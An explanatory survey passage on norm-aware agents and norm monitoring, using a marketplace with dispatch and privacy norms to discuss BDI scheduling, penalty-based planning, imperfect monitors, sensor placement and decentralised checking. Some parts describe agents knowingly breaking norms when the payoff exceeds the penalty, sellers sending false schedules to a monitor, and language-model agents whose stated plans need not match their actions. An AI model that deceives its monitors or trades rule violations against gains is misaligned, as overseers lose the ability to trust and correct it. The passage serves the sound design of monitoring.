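The agent chooses among its plans by going through them from the highest priority to the lowest. It adds each one to the schedule if every plan in the schedule can still meet its deadline. If the seller cares more about the refund than about the dealer, it dispatches the item. Otherwise it drops that plan and keeps the item. The agent also drops any plan with a forbidden effect if avoiding the sanction matters more than the plan's goal.

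Alechina and colleagues prove that this procedure is fast, with a running time that grows at most with the square of the number of plans. The speed depends on several simplifications, which the marketplace would notice:

- A higher-priority goal outweighs any number of lower-priority ones. A seller that ranked the dealer above a refund would let a hundred orders run late to wait for the dealer. Allowing priorities to add up would make finding the best schedule NP-complete, so no known method would be fast in every case.
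- The schedule may not be the best available. If one plan conflicts with two others of equal priority, the agent may keep that one plan although it could have carried out the other two.
- Prohibitions have no deadlines, because real-time deadlines for them would also make scheduling intractable. N2 ends when the seller dispatches the goods, so it does not fit without some addition.

An N-2APL agent also gives up on an obligation once it can no longer meet the deadline, since the sanction will follow anyway. This is fine for the wedding cake, which is no use after the wedding, but the buyer in order 1 still wants the goods after hour 48. To get the agent to dispatch them late, the marketplace would have to send a new obligation with its own sanction.

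Sanctions are an N-2APL agent's only reason to comply. N2 has no stated consequence, so the agent would have no motive to protect the address. N4 makes the seller responsible for paying the refund but also has no stated consequence for refusing. In N-2APL, the organisation imposes sanctions itself, so the marketplace would do better to deduct the delivery fee from the seller's account.

N-Jason, which Lee and colleagues published in 2014, brings similar scheduling to Jason. The programmer attaches priorities and deadlines to plans and events. The agent can also respond to a new norm if it concerns actions the agent can already perform. A seller could therefore join a second marketplace that has a 24-hour dispatch rule without being reprogrammed.

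### A goal for each norm

Both N-2APL and N-Jason change the software that runs the agent, so a seller using an ordinary BDI platform could not adopt them directly. The newest of these designs, published by Winikoff and colleagues in 2026, avoids this by turning each norm into a goal with three ordinary plans: violate the norm, conform to it, or do nothing because it does not apply. The programmer links this goal to the point in the agent's existing plans where the norm matters, and describes the consequences of each option.

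One example is a commuter who must have a ticket on public transport or pay a fine. The ticket costs 1, and the expected fine, given the chance of being caught, is 1.5. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how much it values spending on public services. With a factor of 0.5, the ticket counts as 0.5 and the agent buys one, but with a factor of 2, it counts as 2 and the agent travels without one. In a third case, driving costs less than either option, so the norm makes the agent change its plan and drive.

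For N1, an agent following the plan to conform would dispatch the item and give up the dealer's offer, while an agent following the plan to violate would keep the item and accept the refund. If the buyer had cancelled, the third plan would apply. The programmer could also add the refund to the description of any slow delivery plan, so that the agent would consider it before choosing a supplier.

Prohibitions on states are harder to handle, because BDI platforms do not normally check in advance whether a series of steps will lead to a forbidden state. Winikoff and colleagues suggest prohibiting the action that leads to the state instead. They tested the design on variations of the commuting example, including concession tickets and working from home. The agent made the intended choices, but they have not yet measured how much the design slows down a larger agent.

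### Weighing goals against violations

All the BDI designs above choose from plans that somebody has written. Shams and colleagues have the agent construct its plans, including those that violate norms, and compare them by a single number:

```
utility of a plan = value of the goals it achieves
                    - cost of the norms it violates
```

Suppose that completing order 1 is worth 20 to the seller, hearing the dealer's price is worth 8, and the refund costs 5:

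| Plan | Goals | Cost of violation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch by hour 48 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Wait for the dealer, then dispatch at hour 50 | 20 + 8 | 5 | 23 |
| Wait for the dealer and never dispatch | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The seller chooses the second plan, so it knowingly violates N1. To prevent this, the marketplace would have to make a late dispatch cost more than 8. That threshold holds only if the monitor catches every violation. If the penalty were 10 but the seller expected the monitor to miss three violations in ten, the seller could count the cost as 7 and still wait. The formula, however, always subtracts the full cost.

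In the paper's example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. A norm prohibits building a shelter too soon after a shock, and each violation subtracts 5 from a plan's score. One plan runs only the hospital and scores 25. Another achieves both goals but violates the norm twice, and scores 33. A third achieves both without any violation, by ordering the actions differently, and scores 43. Without the third plan, the agent would have been right, by its own values, to violate the norm. An agent that chose between two ready-made plans might never have found the third.

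The program uses Answer Set Programming, in which the programmer describes what counts as a solution and a solver searches for all the solutions. Shams and colleagues prove that the solver's answers correspond exactly to the valid plans. They also assume that every deadline falls before the plan ends. Without that assumption, the seller could escape the penalty for violating N1 with a plan that ended at hour 47.

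### The 2025 penalty framework

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, also use Answer Set Programming but rank plans by penalty points and time. The designer writes norms in a policy language that can express exceptions, and attaches a penalty to each rule. N2 and N3 could look like this:

```
n2(O,X): normally ¬permitted(disclose(O,X)) if awaiting_dispatch(O)
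n3(O,X): normally permitted(disclose(O,X))  if assigned(X,O)
prefer(n3(O,X), n2(O,X))
penalty(n2(O,X), 3)
```

A translator turns these rules into a program for the solver. At each step of a possible plan, the solver works out which rules apply and adds points for each one the agent breaks. Because every rule has a label, the output also shows which rules added points.

The agent runs in one of two modes. In non-emergency mode, it chooses the plan with the fewest penalty points and uses time only to break ties. In emergency mode, it prioritizes time. In one example, where a self-driving car crosses a small town, the non-emergency plan takes 67 units of time and breaks no rules. The emergency plan takes 30 units and incurs 15 penalty points for speeding and entering a closed street. By the paper's figures, the car could have saved another 10 units at no extra penalty by driving faster on two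 roads. The published plan is therefore not the best for its mode, unless the model limits speeds on those roads in a way the paper does not mention.

Tummala and Inclezan treat some rules as too important to break for the sake of saving time. They forbid any plan that breaks the rules about pedestrians and school buses, even in an emergency. In one test, their agent stops for people crossing the road in front of the car, but an agent using an earlier framework's "risky" mode, which looks only for the shortest plan, drives on.

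They compared the two frameworks in two simulated settings:

| | Penalty framework | Earlier framework |
|---|---|---|
| 14 tasks in a building with locked doors and fires | Under 0.5 seconds | 2.3 to 3.4 seconds |
| 13 driving tasks | 3.6 to 18.6 seconds | 0.6 to 1.8 seconds |

In the building, both frameworks found plans of the same length. The new framework took longer to solve the driving tasks because it also has to choose a speed for each road. The solver was later changed to ignore rules about actions the car could not physically perform, which reduced the solving times for driving to between 2.6 and 6.0 seconds. That is still slow for a town with 14 locations and 11 rules. Before this change, increasing the number of possible speeds from six to eight more than doubled the time for several tasks. The claim that the new plans are better rests on examples such as the pedestrians, and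 on penalties that the researchers chose for illustration.

For the seller, both modes are cruder than the utility formula. In non-emergency mode, the seller would never keep the item for the dealer if it could dispatch on time, however good the offer. In emergency mode, it would accept any penalty to save a little time. Tummala and Inclezan also describe a mode that minimises penalties within a time limit, which would suit a courier better than a trader. Their rules don't include deadlines, so the designer would have to build the 48-hour deadline into the description of the marketplace.

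Such simulations can also help norm writers. If a simulated seller keeps breaking N1 because the refund is cheap, the marketplace can discover this before real sellers do.

### May a monitor inspect an agent's mind?

A BDI agent stores its beliefs and intentions in a form that another program could read, so a monitor could in principle inspect them. Researchers disagree about whether the monitor should rely on them.

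One argument for inspection is that some norms concern beliefs. Suppose the marketplace forbids sellers from saying anything they believe to be false. A seller tells a buyer that an item is in stock, but the warehouse is empty. The log shows the false statement but not whether the seller lied or had an outdated stock list. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith noted that checking such a norm requires access to the agent's reasoning.

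A monitor could also use an agent's intentions to predict violations. If the monitor could read the seller's schedule at hour 10 and found a plan to keep the item until hour 50, it could warn the buyer 38 hours before the deadline at hour 48. A monitor that checks only events would find nothing wrong until then.

Modgil and colleagues instead use a monitor that relies on reports from trusted observers, because outsiders cannot inspect the agents' minds in an open system. A monitor that depended on the agents' beliefs and intentions would need them to cooperate, and a seller that planned to cheat would have a reason to send a false schedule. Even N-2APL, whose agents have explicit goals and plans, leaves monitoring to an outside organisation that checks behaviour and its effects on the environment.

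The second view is more convincing for a marketplace with independent sellers. The operator can often replace a norm about beliefs with one about behaviour, such as "a seller must not advertise an item that the warehouse record shows as sold". Such a norm also penalises honest mistakes, so the operator might allow an hour for corrections. A company that monitors its own agents can read their beliefs without asking anybody, and could use them to tell a lie from a mistake. It should still treat an intention to break a norm as grounds for a warning, not as a violation, because the seller may drop its plan at hour 40 if the dealer withdraws, and so comply with N1.

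### What carries over to language models

An agent built on a language model has no explicit belief base where a program could look up whether the agent believes that N1 applies to order 1. The agent's instructions, its observations and any norms it knows about are all text, and the model generates the next action from that text.

A designer can keep that record outside the model, in a program that tracks the norm instances and gives the model the duties that apply and their deadlines. This could help smaller models, which had trouble tracking the order of events in the 2026 experiments by Alamdari and colleagues. Their interventions included a similar reminder, but the overall reduction in violations does not show how much the reminder contributed.

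Filtering plans is harder to carry over to language models. N-2APL can reject a whole plan in advance because the programmer has declared the effects of every action. A language model's plan is text with no declared effects, so software such as AgentSpec (Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks each action just before it runs. If the check rejects an action, the agent may find a compliant alternative, as it usually did in Kekatos and colleagues' simulations. A BDI agent similarly tries another plan when one is unavailable. For N1, however, the check can come too late, because once the seller has given the item to the dealer, no later action can put order 1 in the post on time.

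The proofs about scheduling do not apply to a model, because they require fixed priorities and known durations. A designer could tell the model that a late dispatch carries a penalty of 5, but the model may not give that penalty the same weight each time. If the trade-off matters, an ordinary planner can calculate it and give the model the chosen plan to carry out.

When an N-2APL agent has a plan to dispatch order 1, the interpreter executes that plan. A language model's written reasoning is not a substitute for such beliefs and intentions, because no mechanism forces the model's later actions to match a sentence like "I will dispatch order 1 tomorrow". A marketplace could use that sentence to decide which orders to watch, but it should wait for the courier's record before marking N1 as fulfilled.

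## What can a monitor conclude when it misses events?

The verdicts so far depend on the marketplace log containing everything that happened. Suppose a courier's scanner fails and the log never records the dispatch of order 2 at hour 60. At hour 68, the monitor finds a payment, a deadline and no dispatch, so it reports a violation of N1 that the seller did not commit. Now suppose the log contains the dispatch but not the message to the advertiser at hour 30. The monitor finds no disclosure between payment and dispatch, so it wrongly reports that the seller complied with N2.

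The two errors differ because the rules use the missing events differently. A violation of N1 requires that there was no dispatch, and under negation as failure the program accepts this whenever it cannot find one. A violation of N2 requires a disclosure, which the program must find in the log. Other gaps produce the same two kinds of error:

| Missing event | What the monitor reports | Error |
|---|---|---|
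| Courier assigned to order 1 (hour 3) | Seller violated N2 at hour 5 | False alarm |
| Buyer pays for order 2 (hour 20) | Nothing, because no norm becomes active for order 2 | Missed violation of N2 at hour 30 |
| Address sent to advertiser (hour 30) | Seller complied with N2 on order 2 | Missed violation |
| Order 2 dispatched (hour 60) | Seller violated N1 at hour 68 | False alarm |
| Refund for order 1 (hour 70) | Seller violated N4 at hour 72 | False alarm |

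One gap can cause several errors. Without a record of the dispatch at hour 60, the monitor also applies a refund deadline of hour 92 to order 2 and will report a second false violation when no refund arrives. N2 also stays in force for that order indefinitely.

When violations are rare, a few lost records can make many of the reports false. Suppose sellers dispatch 980 of 1,000 orders on time and 20 late, and the log loses 1% of dispatch records at random. The monitor reports all 20 late orders and about 10 punctual ones, so a third of its reports are false. If the log loses 5% of dispatch records, the monitor reports about 49 punctual orders, and 71% of its reports are false. The marketplace should therefore ask the seller for a courier's receipt before it acts on a missed deadline. Losing 1% of messages affects the monitoring of N2 much less, because the monitor misses only about one disclosure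 in a hundred.

### Records that arrive late

A late record causes the same errors as a missing one, but only until it arrives. The monitor can then withdraw its report, as RTEC does when it recomputes a window. That is enough if the report led only to a warning, but by then the seller may have paid a refund or lost customers.

The monitor can instead wait before giving a verdict. If couriers always upload their records within six hours, the monitor can judge at hour 74 whether the seller met the hour-68 deadline. A seller who was late then has only 18 hours left to pay the refund, because N4's 24 hours began at hour 68.

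Waiting also helps when records arrive out of order, because the monitor can sort them by timestamp before checking them, but waiting does not recover a record that never arrives.

### Sound and complete monitors

A monitor is sound if every violation it reports really happened, and complete if it reports every violation that happened. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a monitor can be sound by reporting nothing or complete by reporting every possible violation.

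A monitor with gaps in its records can remain sound if it can return the verdict "unknown". "Unknown" differs from "inconclusive", which is the verdict on an order whose deadline has not passed. The deadline will settle an inconclusive verdict, but the verdict on N2 may stay unknown forever if nobody recorded what the seller sent at hour 30.

Criado shows how to build such a monitor. It starts with complete knowledge of the initial state and then follows three rules:

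- It keeps a fact from one moment to the next only if no unseen action could have changed it.
- It judges a norm only when it knows that the norm is in force.
- It treats the absence of an action as evidence only if its sensors always detect that action.

Under the last rule, the marketplace can report a missed deadline only if every dispatch passes a working scanner. Criado first proves by induction that the monitor's beliefs about the world are never false, then proves that its verdicts are sound. The proof assumes that observations may be missing but are never wrong.

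When events are missing from the log, a sound monitor may be unable to report a violation, even of a norm that seems unrelated to those events. Suppose the log contains every message but may miss dispatches. At hour 30, it records the seller sending the address for order 2 to an advertiser. The goods might already have left, so the monitor can't determine whether N2 still applies and must return "unknown". If the log then records the dispatch at hour 60, and an order can leave only once, the goods were still in the warehouse at hour 30. A monitor that can revise old verdicts could now report the violation.

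### When is a monitor good enough for a norm?

A designer would like to know before deployment whether a monitor will record enough to detect violations. Nils Bulling, Mehdi Dastani and Max Knobbout studied this in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) by asking which traces a monitor can distinguish. If a monitor records that a seller sent an address but not who received it, it cannot distinguish a trace where the address went to the courier from one where it went to an advertiser. A monitor is good enough for a norm if it can distinguish every trace that violates the norm from every trace that complies.

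Bulling and his co-authors write norms in LTL and distinguish several types of monitor, including ideal, correct and faulty ones. They also examine how to combine monitors that are inadequate alone. In the marketplace, the message server records who received each address, and the order system records which courier has which order. Together they can check N2 and its exception N3, which neither can do alone.

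Deciding whether a monitor always detects violations of a norm correctly is no harder than LTL model checking, which is PSPACE-complete. Like model checking, this test needs a model of what the agents might do. The marketplace could model everything its platform allows sellers to do.

The norms apply to infinite traces, so a monitor can pass the test for a norm without a deadline, such as "the seller eventually dispatches the order", but never be able to report a violation of it.

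### Replacing a norm with one the monitor can check

If the monitor is not good enough, the designer can add sensors or change the norm. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives a method for changing the norm. It describes a monitor as a finite set of yes-or-no questions about the current state. Two states look the same if every question has the same answer in both, and two finite traces look the same if their states look the same at every step. The monitor reports a violation if every trace that looks like the observed one violates the norm, and compliance if every such trace complies. Otherwise the verdict is undefined. A monitor is perfect for a norm if its verdict is never undefined.

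In one example, a car must not exceed 60 mph on a stretch of road, and its speed can be 60, 70 or 80 mph. A camera monitors the road but can tell only whether the speed is above 70. It reports a violation at 80, but at 60 or 70 the verdict is undefined.

The method replaces each part of the norm with a version that the monitor can check. For any condition φ, it defines two approximations:

- φ⁻ covers only the observations that guarantee φ.
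- φ⁺ covers every observation that is compatible with φ.

For the condition "the speed is 60", φ⁻ is empty, because no observation guarantees it, and φ⁺ is "the speed is 60 or 70". (The paper's own example gives the observation for 80 mph as φ⁺, which contradicts its definition.) With *c* as the activation condition and *d* as the deadline, the replacements are:

```
obligation:   (c, O(φ), d)  →  (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻)
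prohibition:  (c, P(φ), d)  →  (c⁻, P(φ⁻), d⁺)
```

The new obligation and the new prohibition each apply only when the old one certainly does. Anything that might be performance satisfies the new obligation, and its deadline passes only when the old deadline certainly has. The new prohibition covers only conduct that is certainly forbidden, and ends as soon as the old one might have ended. For example, the speed limit becomes a ban on driving at 80 mph.

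Alechina and colleagues prove that a violation of the replacement norm is always a violation of the original, so nobody is punished unfairly. They also prove that no other replacement of the same form with this guarantee detects more violations, if the replacement must work in every system that fits the designer's background assumptions.

How much the new norm misses depends on what the monitor can check. Suppose the marketplace can check whether the recipient of an address is a courier company, but not which courier has the order. N2 then becomes a ban on sending the address to anyone except a courier company. The monitor still catches the message to the advertiser but misses an address sent to the wrong courier. If it cannot see recipients, every message might be going to the right courier, so the new norm bans nothing.

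Agents may also change their behaviour when they learn of the new norm. Alechina and colleagues argue that agents need to know which norms are in force to decide whether to comply. But a driver who knows that the camera does not flag 70 mph has less reason to drive at 60. The operator could keep the original norm in the rulebook and use the weaker one only to decide on penalties, but drivers might still work out the threshold.

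When a missed violation does more harm than a false accusation, the designer can make the norm stricter. The marketplace could forbid sellers to send addresses in any message and give couriers the addresses itself. The monitor could then check compliance without knowing a message's recipient, though honest sellers would lose a convenient way to reach their couriers.

The calculation can be slow because a monitor with *n* questions can distinguish up to 2^*n* kinds of state, or up to 1,024 with 10 questions. Alechina and colleagues show that no method is likely to avoid exponential growth in the worst case. But the designer does the calculation only once, before the monitor runs.

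### Reconstructing unseen actions

The monitor applies the replacement norm to each observation without considering how an agent could have reached that state, though considering this can sometimes reveal what the agent did. Suppose the dispatch of order 2 is missing from the log, but the buyer confirms delivery at hour 66. The seller must have dispatched the goods before they arrived, and therefore before the deadline at hour 68. If the buyer instead confirms delivery at hour 75, the dispatch could have been on time or late, so the verdict on N1 stays unknown.

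*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* turns this reasoning into an algorithm. The designer describes each action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. The monitor then works through each step of the trace:

1. It records the effects of the actions it saw, and uses the actions it sees at the next step to learn more about the state in between.
2. For each agent it did not see, it lists the actions that fit the states before and after.
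3. If only one action fits, it concludes that the agent performed that action. It adds the action's preconditions and effects to what it knows, which may rule out actions by other agents, and repeats the search.
4. If several actions fit and all of them are forbidden, it reports a violation without knowing which action the agent performed.

This approximate version considers each agent separately. The full version searches for every combination of actions that the unseen agents could have performed together, and accepts only actions that appear in all of them. That search can take exponential time, while the approximate version's time grows with the square of the number of agents.

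In the paper's example, three robots move between six offices, and no robot may enter an office that another occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. Robot r1 starts in office *a*, r2 in *d* and r3 in *e*. At the first step, the cameras see only r1 move from *a* to *b*. At the second step, they see r3 move from *a* to *b*.

So r3 was in *a* after the first step, and must have moved there from *e*. Office *a* was occupied when the step began, so r3 broke the rule. The monitor never sees r2, but every robot must move at each step in this example, and the only corridors from *d* lead to *a* and *e*, both occupied at the start. So r2 broke the rule too, although the monitor doesn't know which office it entered. A monitor that used only the observed moves would have found neither violation.

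The researchers simulated buildings with 3 to 500 offices and 2 to 250 robots that chose their moves at random. They ran each simulation for 100 steps and repeated it 100 times. The approximate method detected many more violations than a monitor that used only what the cameras saw:

| Corridors with cameras | Violations detected from observed moves only | Violations detected with reconstruction |
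|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% |

In small buildings, where the full search was feasible, it did no better than the approximate method. With cameras in 40% of the corridors, the full search detected 68% of violations and the approximate method 72%. The approximate method detected more because it also counts violations where the exact move is unknown, which the full search as written does not.

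Reconstruction works best when agents have few choices. In large buildings with only as many corridors as offices, it raised detection from 51% to 98%. With a corridor between every pair of offices, it raised detection only from 42% to 56%.

A second set of simulations used random actions and norms, including obligations. When the monitor had a 40% chance of seeing each action, reconstruction raised the detection of violations from 35% to 68%. With no more than five agents, the full search detected 56%, the approximate method 45% and the ordinary monitor 32%. These results are somewhat high for all the monitors because the simulation always identified the agents that had done nothing. In the larger simulations, the approximate method detected 44% of violations even with no chance of seeing any other action.

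The marketplace could use reconstruction for deliveries and dispatches but not for disclosures, because a seller can send thousands of different messages at any moment and very few of them change the state of an order. The method also assumes that only the known agents change the world and that each action always has the same effect. If a cleaner carried r3 into office *a*, the monitor would wrongly attribute the move to the robot.

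### Choosing which agents to watch

A monitor that can watch only some of the agents can at least choose them well. Criado and Such (2016), in *Selective Norm Monitoring*, have the monitor predict what each agent could do next. If an agent has only one possible action, the monitor takes that action for granted and doesn't need to watch. It gives every other agent a score:

```
score =   (actions that might be relevant / all possible actions)
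        × (actions that are certainly relevant / all possible actions)
```

An action is relevant if it would violate a prohibition or fulfil an obligation. The two fractions differ when the monitor cannot determine whether a norm is in force.

Their example is a file-sharing service that forbids users to open a file somebody else has open:

| User | Situation | Possible next actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
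| u1 | Not logged in | Start a session | None needed |
| u2 | Has file f1 open | Upload, download or close f1 | 0 |
| u3 | Logged in with no file open | End the session, open f1 or open f2 | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 |

The paper misprints the last score as 0.17. If the monitor can watch only one user, it watches u3 and catches the violation when u3 opens f1. In the marketplace, a seller with no orders awaiting dispatch cannot violate N1 or N2, so the monitor could ignore that seller's messages.

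Criado and Such compared this method with a monitor that chose agents at random. The first test used 1 to 100 simulated agents with up to 20 actions and randomly generated norms. The second used more than 2,900 rules from US laws on when health departments may release patients' data, with simulated doctors, patients and requests. Each doctor decided at random whether to check the law before sending data.

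| Share of agents watched | Random norms: random choice | Random norms: selection | Patient data: random choice | Patient data: selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 26% | 20% | 33% |
| 40% | 26% | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| 60% | 40% | 61% | 60% | 77% |
| 80% | 52% | 76% | 80% | 95% |

In the first test, a monitor that watched a random 80% of the agents caught only 52% of violations. The unwatched agents kept changing the state of the system, so the monitor often could not tell which norms were in force. In the second test, a monitor that watched randomly chosen doctors caught violations in proportion to the share of doctors it watched, presumably because a patient's disease and the state's law did not change between steps.

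The score suits these simulations better than it would suit a real marketplace, because it treats all of an agent's possible actions as equally likely, and the simulated agents chose at random. A seller that could send any of a thousand harmless messages or one forbidden one would get a score close to zero, even if it intended to send the forbidden one. Criado and Such suggest giving more weight to agents that have broken norms before, and to more important norms. The marketplace could also check a few low-scoring sellers at random, so that no seller could rely on being ignored.

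### Choosing which sensors to install

The operator makes some choices earlier, when buying equipment. Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, study where to place monitors on a limited budget when each has a cost and can see only part of the environment. Criado studies a similar problem in the smart home where residents must not open windows while the air conditioner is on. Two more norms forbid residents to raise or lower the thermostat. The budget is 5, a device that observes the air conditioner and thermostat costs 5, and a window sensor costs 1.

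If the owner buys the cheap window sensor, the monitor detects no violations. It cannot observe the thermostat. It detects when a resident opens the window, but cannot determine whether the air conditioner is on.

To avoid such mistakes, Criado gives each norm up to one point, according to how much of it the sensors can observe. The window norm has three parts: opening the window, the air conditioner being on (which activates the norm), and the air conditioner being off (which ends it). The two thermostat norms always apply, so each has only one part.

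| Equipment | Thermostat norms | Window norm | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window sensor | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Air-conditioner device | 2 | 2/3 | 8/3 | 5 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The owner cannot afford both, so the best choice is the air-conditioner device, which lets the monitor enforce both thermostat norms.

With many sensors, finding the best combination is NP-hard. Criado's algorithm builds one selection by repeatedly choosing the sensor that adds the most points, and another by choosing the one that adds the most points per unit of cost, then keeps the better selection. Adding sensors to a selection never increases the points that another sensor would add, so the result is guaranteed to reach a certain fraction of the best possible score. In Criado's simulations and benchmark tests, the method detected more violations and fulfilments than other practical methods, and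 slightly fewer than an exhaustive search.

The guarantee applies to points, which only estimate how many violations the monitor will detect. The window sensor adds a third of a point, even though its information is useless alone. In the marketplace, a record of messages and a list of courier assignments would each add points for N2 and N3, though the monitor needs both to judge the message at hour 5. After choosing the equipment, the owner should therefore check which norms the monitor can enforce. Criado calls a norm perfectly detectable if the sensors observe its action and directly sense when it starts and ends. It is partially detectable if the monitor must infer the start or end from other actions. Any other norm is non-detectable.

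### Norms that are impossible or too expensive to check

Vázquez-Salceda and his co-authors point out that a norm can be unverifiable either because the monitor cannot observe what the norm concerns or because the check is too hard to compute, even with all the necessary data. The address read out over the telephone is an example of the first problem. For the second, suppose a norm requires couriers to deliver each day's parcels by the shortest possible route. The marketplace knows every address and every route taken, but finding the shortest route through hundreds of addresses can take too long.

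Monitors can also miss events because observing all of them is too expensive. A traffic authority could observe speeding anywhere on a motorway but cannot afford cameras along the whole road. Criado and Such consider it infeasible for people to inspect every exchange of patient records, which are mostly free text.

Checking a sample works for norms that are impractical to check on every event. If the marketplace inspects a random 10% of messages, it has a 10% chance of catching a seller who discloses one address. If a seller discloses 20, the chance of catching at least one disclosure is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. To deter a single disclosure, the penalty would have to be at least ten times what the seller gains from it. The marketplace could also replace the courier norm with one that is easier to check, such as a ban on routes more than 20% longer than one its own software has found.

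Sampling messages cannot detect the telephone call, because the call is not among them. The marketplace could look for the call's effects instead. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* suggests this approach with the example of black-market sales, which the authorities cannot see but which lead to money laundering that they can detect. For example, a buyer could give each seller a slightly different spelling of their name, and an advertisement addressed to one of those spellings would point to the seller who received it. Otherwise, the marketplace can use regimentation and keep addresses from sellers altogether.

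## Who should monitor when agents come and go?

The monitors in the previous section sometimes miss events, but they never report false ones. It is reasonable to assume this of a scanner that the marketplace owns, but risky to assume it of a monitor owned by a courier company or a competing seller.

An operator can run one central monitor, connect several monitors in a network, or have the agents check each other:

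| | Central monitor | Network of monitors | The agents themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Everyone relies on one operator | Monitors rely on each other's records | Somebody must verify reports from competitors |
| Delay | None after the record arrives | Time to pass records between monitors | Time until an agent checks |
| If one part fails | All monitoring stops | Norms that need that part go unchecked | Another agent can take over |
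| Who pays | The operator | The organisations that run the monitors | The agents |

For N1 to N4, a central monitor is the simplest choice, because the marketplace already holds the payments, messages and courier assignments. It depends on others mainly for dispatch records.

### Sharing the work between monitors

Testerink (2017), in *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement*, studies networks of monitors, with roads for self-driving cars as the main example. One rule reserves a lane for vehicles with permits when traffic is heavy. One institution keeps the permit records, two others each watch a stretch of road, and a fourth keeps the register of fines. No single institution can both look up permits and measure traffic, so they must share information to detect a violation. Privacy rules may also prevent them from collecting all the data in one place.

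The operator of a network can add a monitor for a new region, or update an existing one, while the others keep running. The operator can also assign each norm to at least two monitors, so that the norm is still checked if one of them fails.

Passing records between monitors delays detection. In one of Testerink's designs, each monitor forwards its observations to its neighbours once per time step, so an observation made three links away arrives three steps late. In a connected network, the delay never exceeds the number of monitors. Suppose five monitors form a line, with the marketplace at one end and a courier's depot at the other, and each forwards its records once an hour. A dispatch record from the depot takes four hours to reach the marketplace. At hour 48, the marketplace's monitor cannot yet judge order 1, because a dispatch record may still be on its way, so it reports the violation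 at hour 52. It raises no false alarm, but the seller has only 20 hours left to pay the refund.

Monitors can also share less than their full observations. In a method by Bauer and Falcone that Testerink describes, monitors exchange partly evaluated LTL formulas, so every monitor must be able to contact every other. In a third design, monitors exchange only verdicts. For example, the marketplace's message server could report whether a seller sent an address to anyone except a given courier, without revealing who received it.

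Testerink's analysis of security assumes that a monitor may be unavailable but otherwise works correctly, so it never sends false information. Modgil and colleagues make a similar assumption about their trusted observers. A courier company that backdated its own dispatch records would violate both assumptions.

### Paying agents to check each other

Agents may decline to monitor because each one must put its own time and effort into checking, while everybody shares the benefit. Suppose the marketplace bans copied photographs in listings, which damage buyers' trust in the whole site. A seller might spend ten minutes checking a competitor's listing, but one more check makes little difference to the site.

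Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, solve this with tokens, which agents earn by finding violations and spend on using the system. Their example is a website where agents post content. For the ban on copied photographs, the mechanism would work like this:

1. The marketplace picks a seller at random to submit a listing. The seller pays one token, which goes to another randomly chosen seller.
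2. Every other seller with fewer than *k* tokens volunteers to check the listing, and the marketplace picks one of them at random.
3. If the listing complies, it goes online and the checker earns nothing.
4. If the listing contains a copied photograph, the marketplace discards it. A randomly chosen seller who has enough tokens pays the checker 1/*b* tokens, where *b* is the share of listings that break the rule.

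If one listing in five breaks the rule, a successful check earns five tokens. A check then earns one token on average, which is the price of a listing.

Payments between sellers keep the total number of tokens constant. If the marketplace collected the fees and paid the rewards itself, the total would depend on how many checks happened to succeed. After a run of successful checks, most sellers would have plenty of tokens and no reason to volunteer, and after a run of unsuccessful ones, many could not afford to post.

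The mechanism covers only norms that forbid a single action, so it cannot enforce N1 or N4, which sellers break by doing nothing. It would also be a poor choice for N2, because a seller checking a message for a buyer's address would have to read the address.

Alechina and colleagues assume that whether a post breaks the norm has an objective answer, and that a checker who finds a violation can provide evidence that others can confirm almost instantly, so there are no disputes. They also assume that agents sign their posts with digital signatures that nobody can forge. In the basic model, a check never misses a violation, though they say they can easily relax this assumption.

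### When can monitoring be perfect?

Who should monitor depends on whether agents gain from violations. Alechina and colleagues first consider accidental violations, where a bad post is worth no more to the agent than a good one. They prove that if there are enough agents, and the agents value future benefits almost as much as present ones, some threshold *k* gives an approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by changing only its own strategy. In this equilibrium, volunteers check every post, so no violation appears on the site.

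There is also an equilibrium in which nobody volunteers, because an agent gains nothing by volunteering alone. The operator should therefore announce the threshold and ask agents to use it.

If a post is worth 1 to the agent and a check costs α, monitoring increases total welfare only when the harm from each published violation exceeds (*b* + α)/*b*. With *b* at 0.2 and α at 0.1, the harm must exceed 1.5 times the value of a post.

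When agents gain from violations, no equilibrium has perfect enforcement. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the checkers catch every violation. An agent then does better by posting something that complies, so nobody attempts a violation.
2. Checkers earn tokens only by finding violations. With none to find, they save effort by claiming to have checked.
3. Without real checks, agents gain by violating the norm, which contradicts the first step.

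The operator can still make violations rare. Suppose a compliant post is worth 1 to an agent and a bad one is worth κ > 1. If the operator orders a check with probability 1 − 1/κ, a bad post goes online with probability 1/κ and is worth 1 on average, the same as a compliant post. The operator must wait until the agent has submitted the post before deciding whether to check it, since otherwise the agent would violate the norm whenever it expected no check.

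The operator then chooses a tolerable rate of bad posts, β\*, and pays 1/β\* tokens for finding one. It also adjusts the probability of a check to the rate β that the checks have found so far:

```
probability of a check = 1 - β* / (β × κ)
```

Suppose a copied photograph doubles the value of a listing (κ = 2) and the marketplace tolerates a copying rate of 1%. If the observed rate is 1%, the marketplace checks half of all listings. If the rate rises to 2%, the marketplace checks 75%, which makes copying unprofitable. If the rate falls to 0.5%, the marketplace stops checking, so copying becomes profitable again and the rate rises.

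The marketplace therefore needs a few violations to keep its checkers interested. It also has to pay 100 tokens for each violation found, and there may be no seller with that many tokens. Alechina and colleagues suggest a variant that would help, in which many agents pay one token each.

### Coming back under a new name

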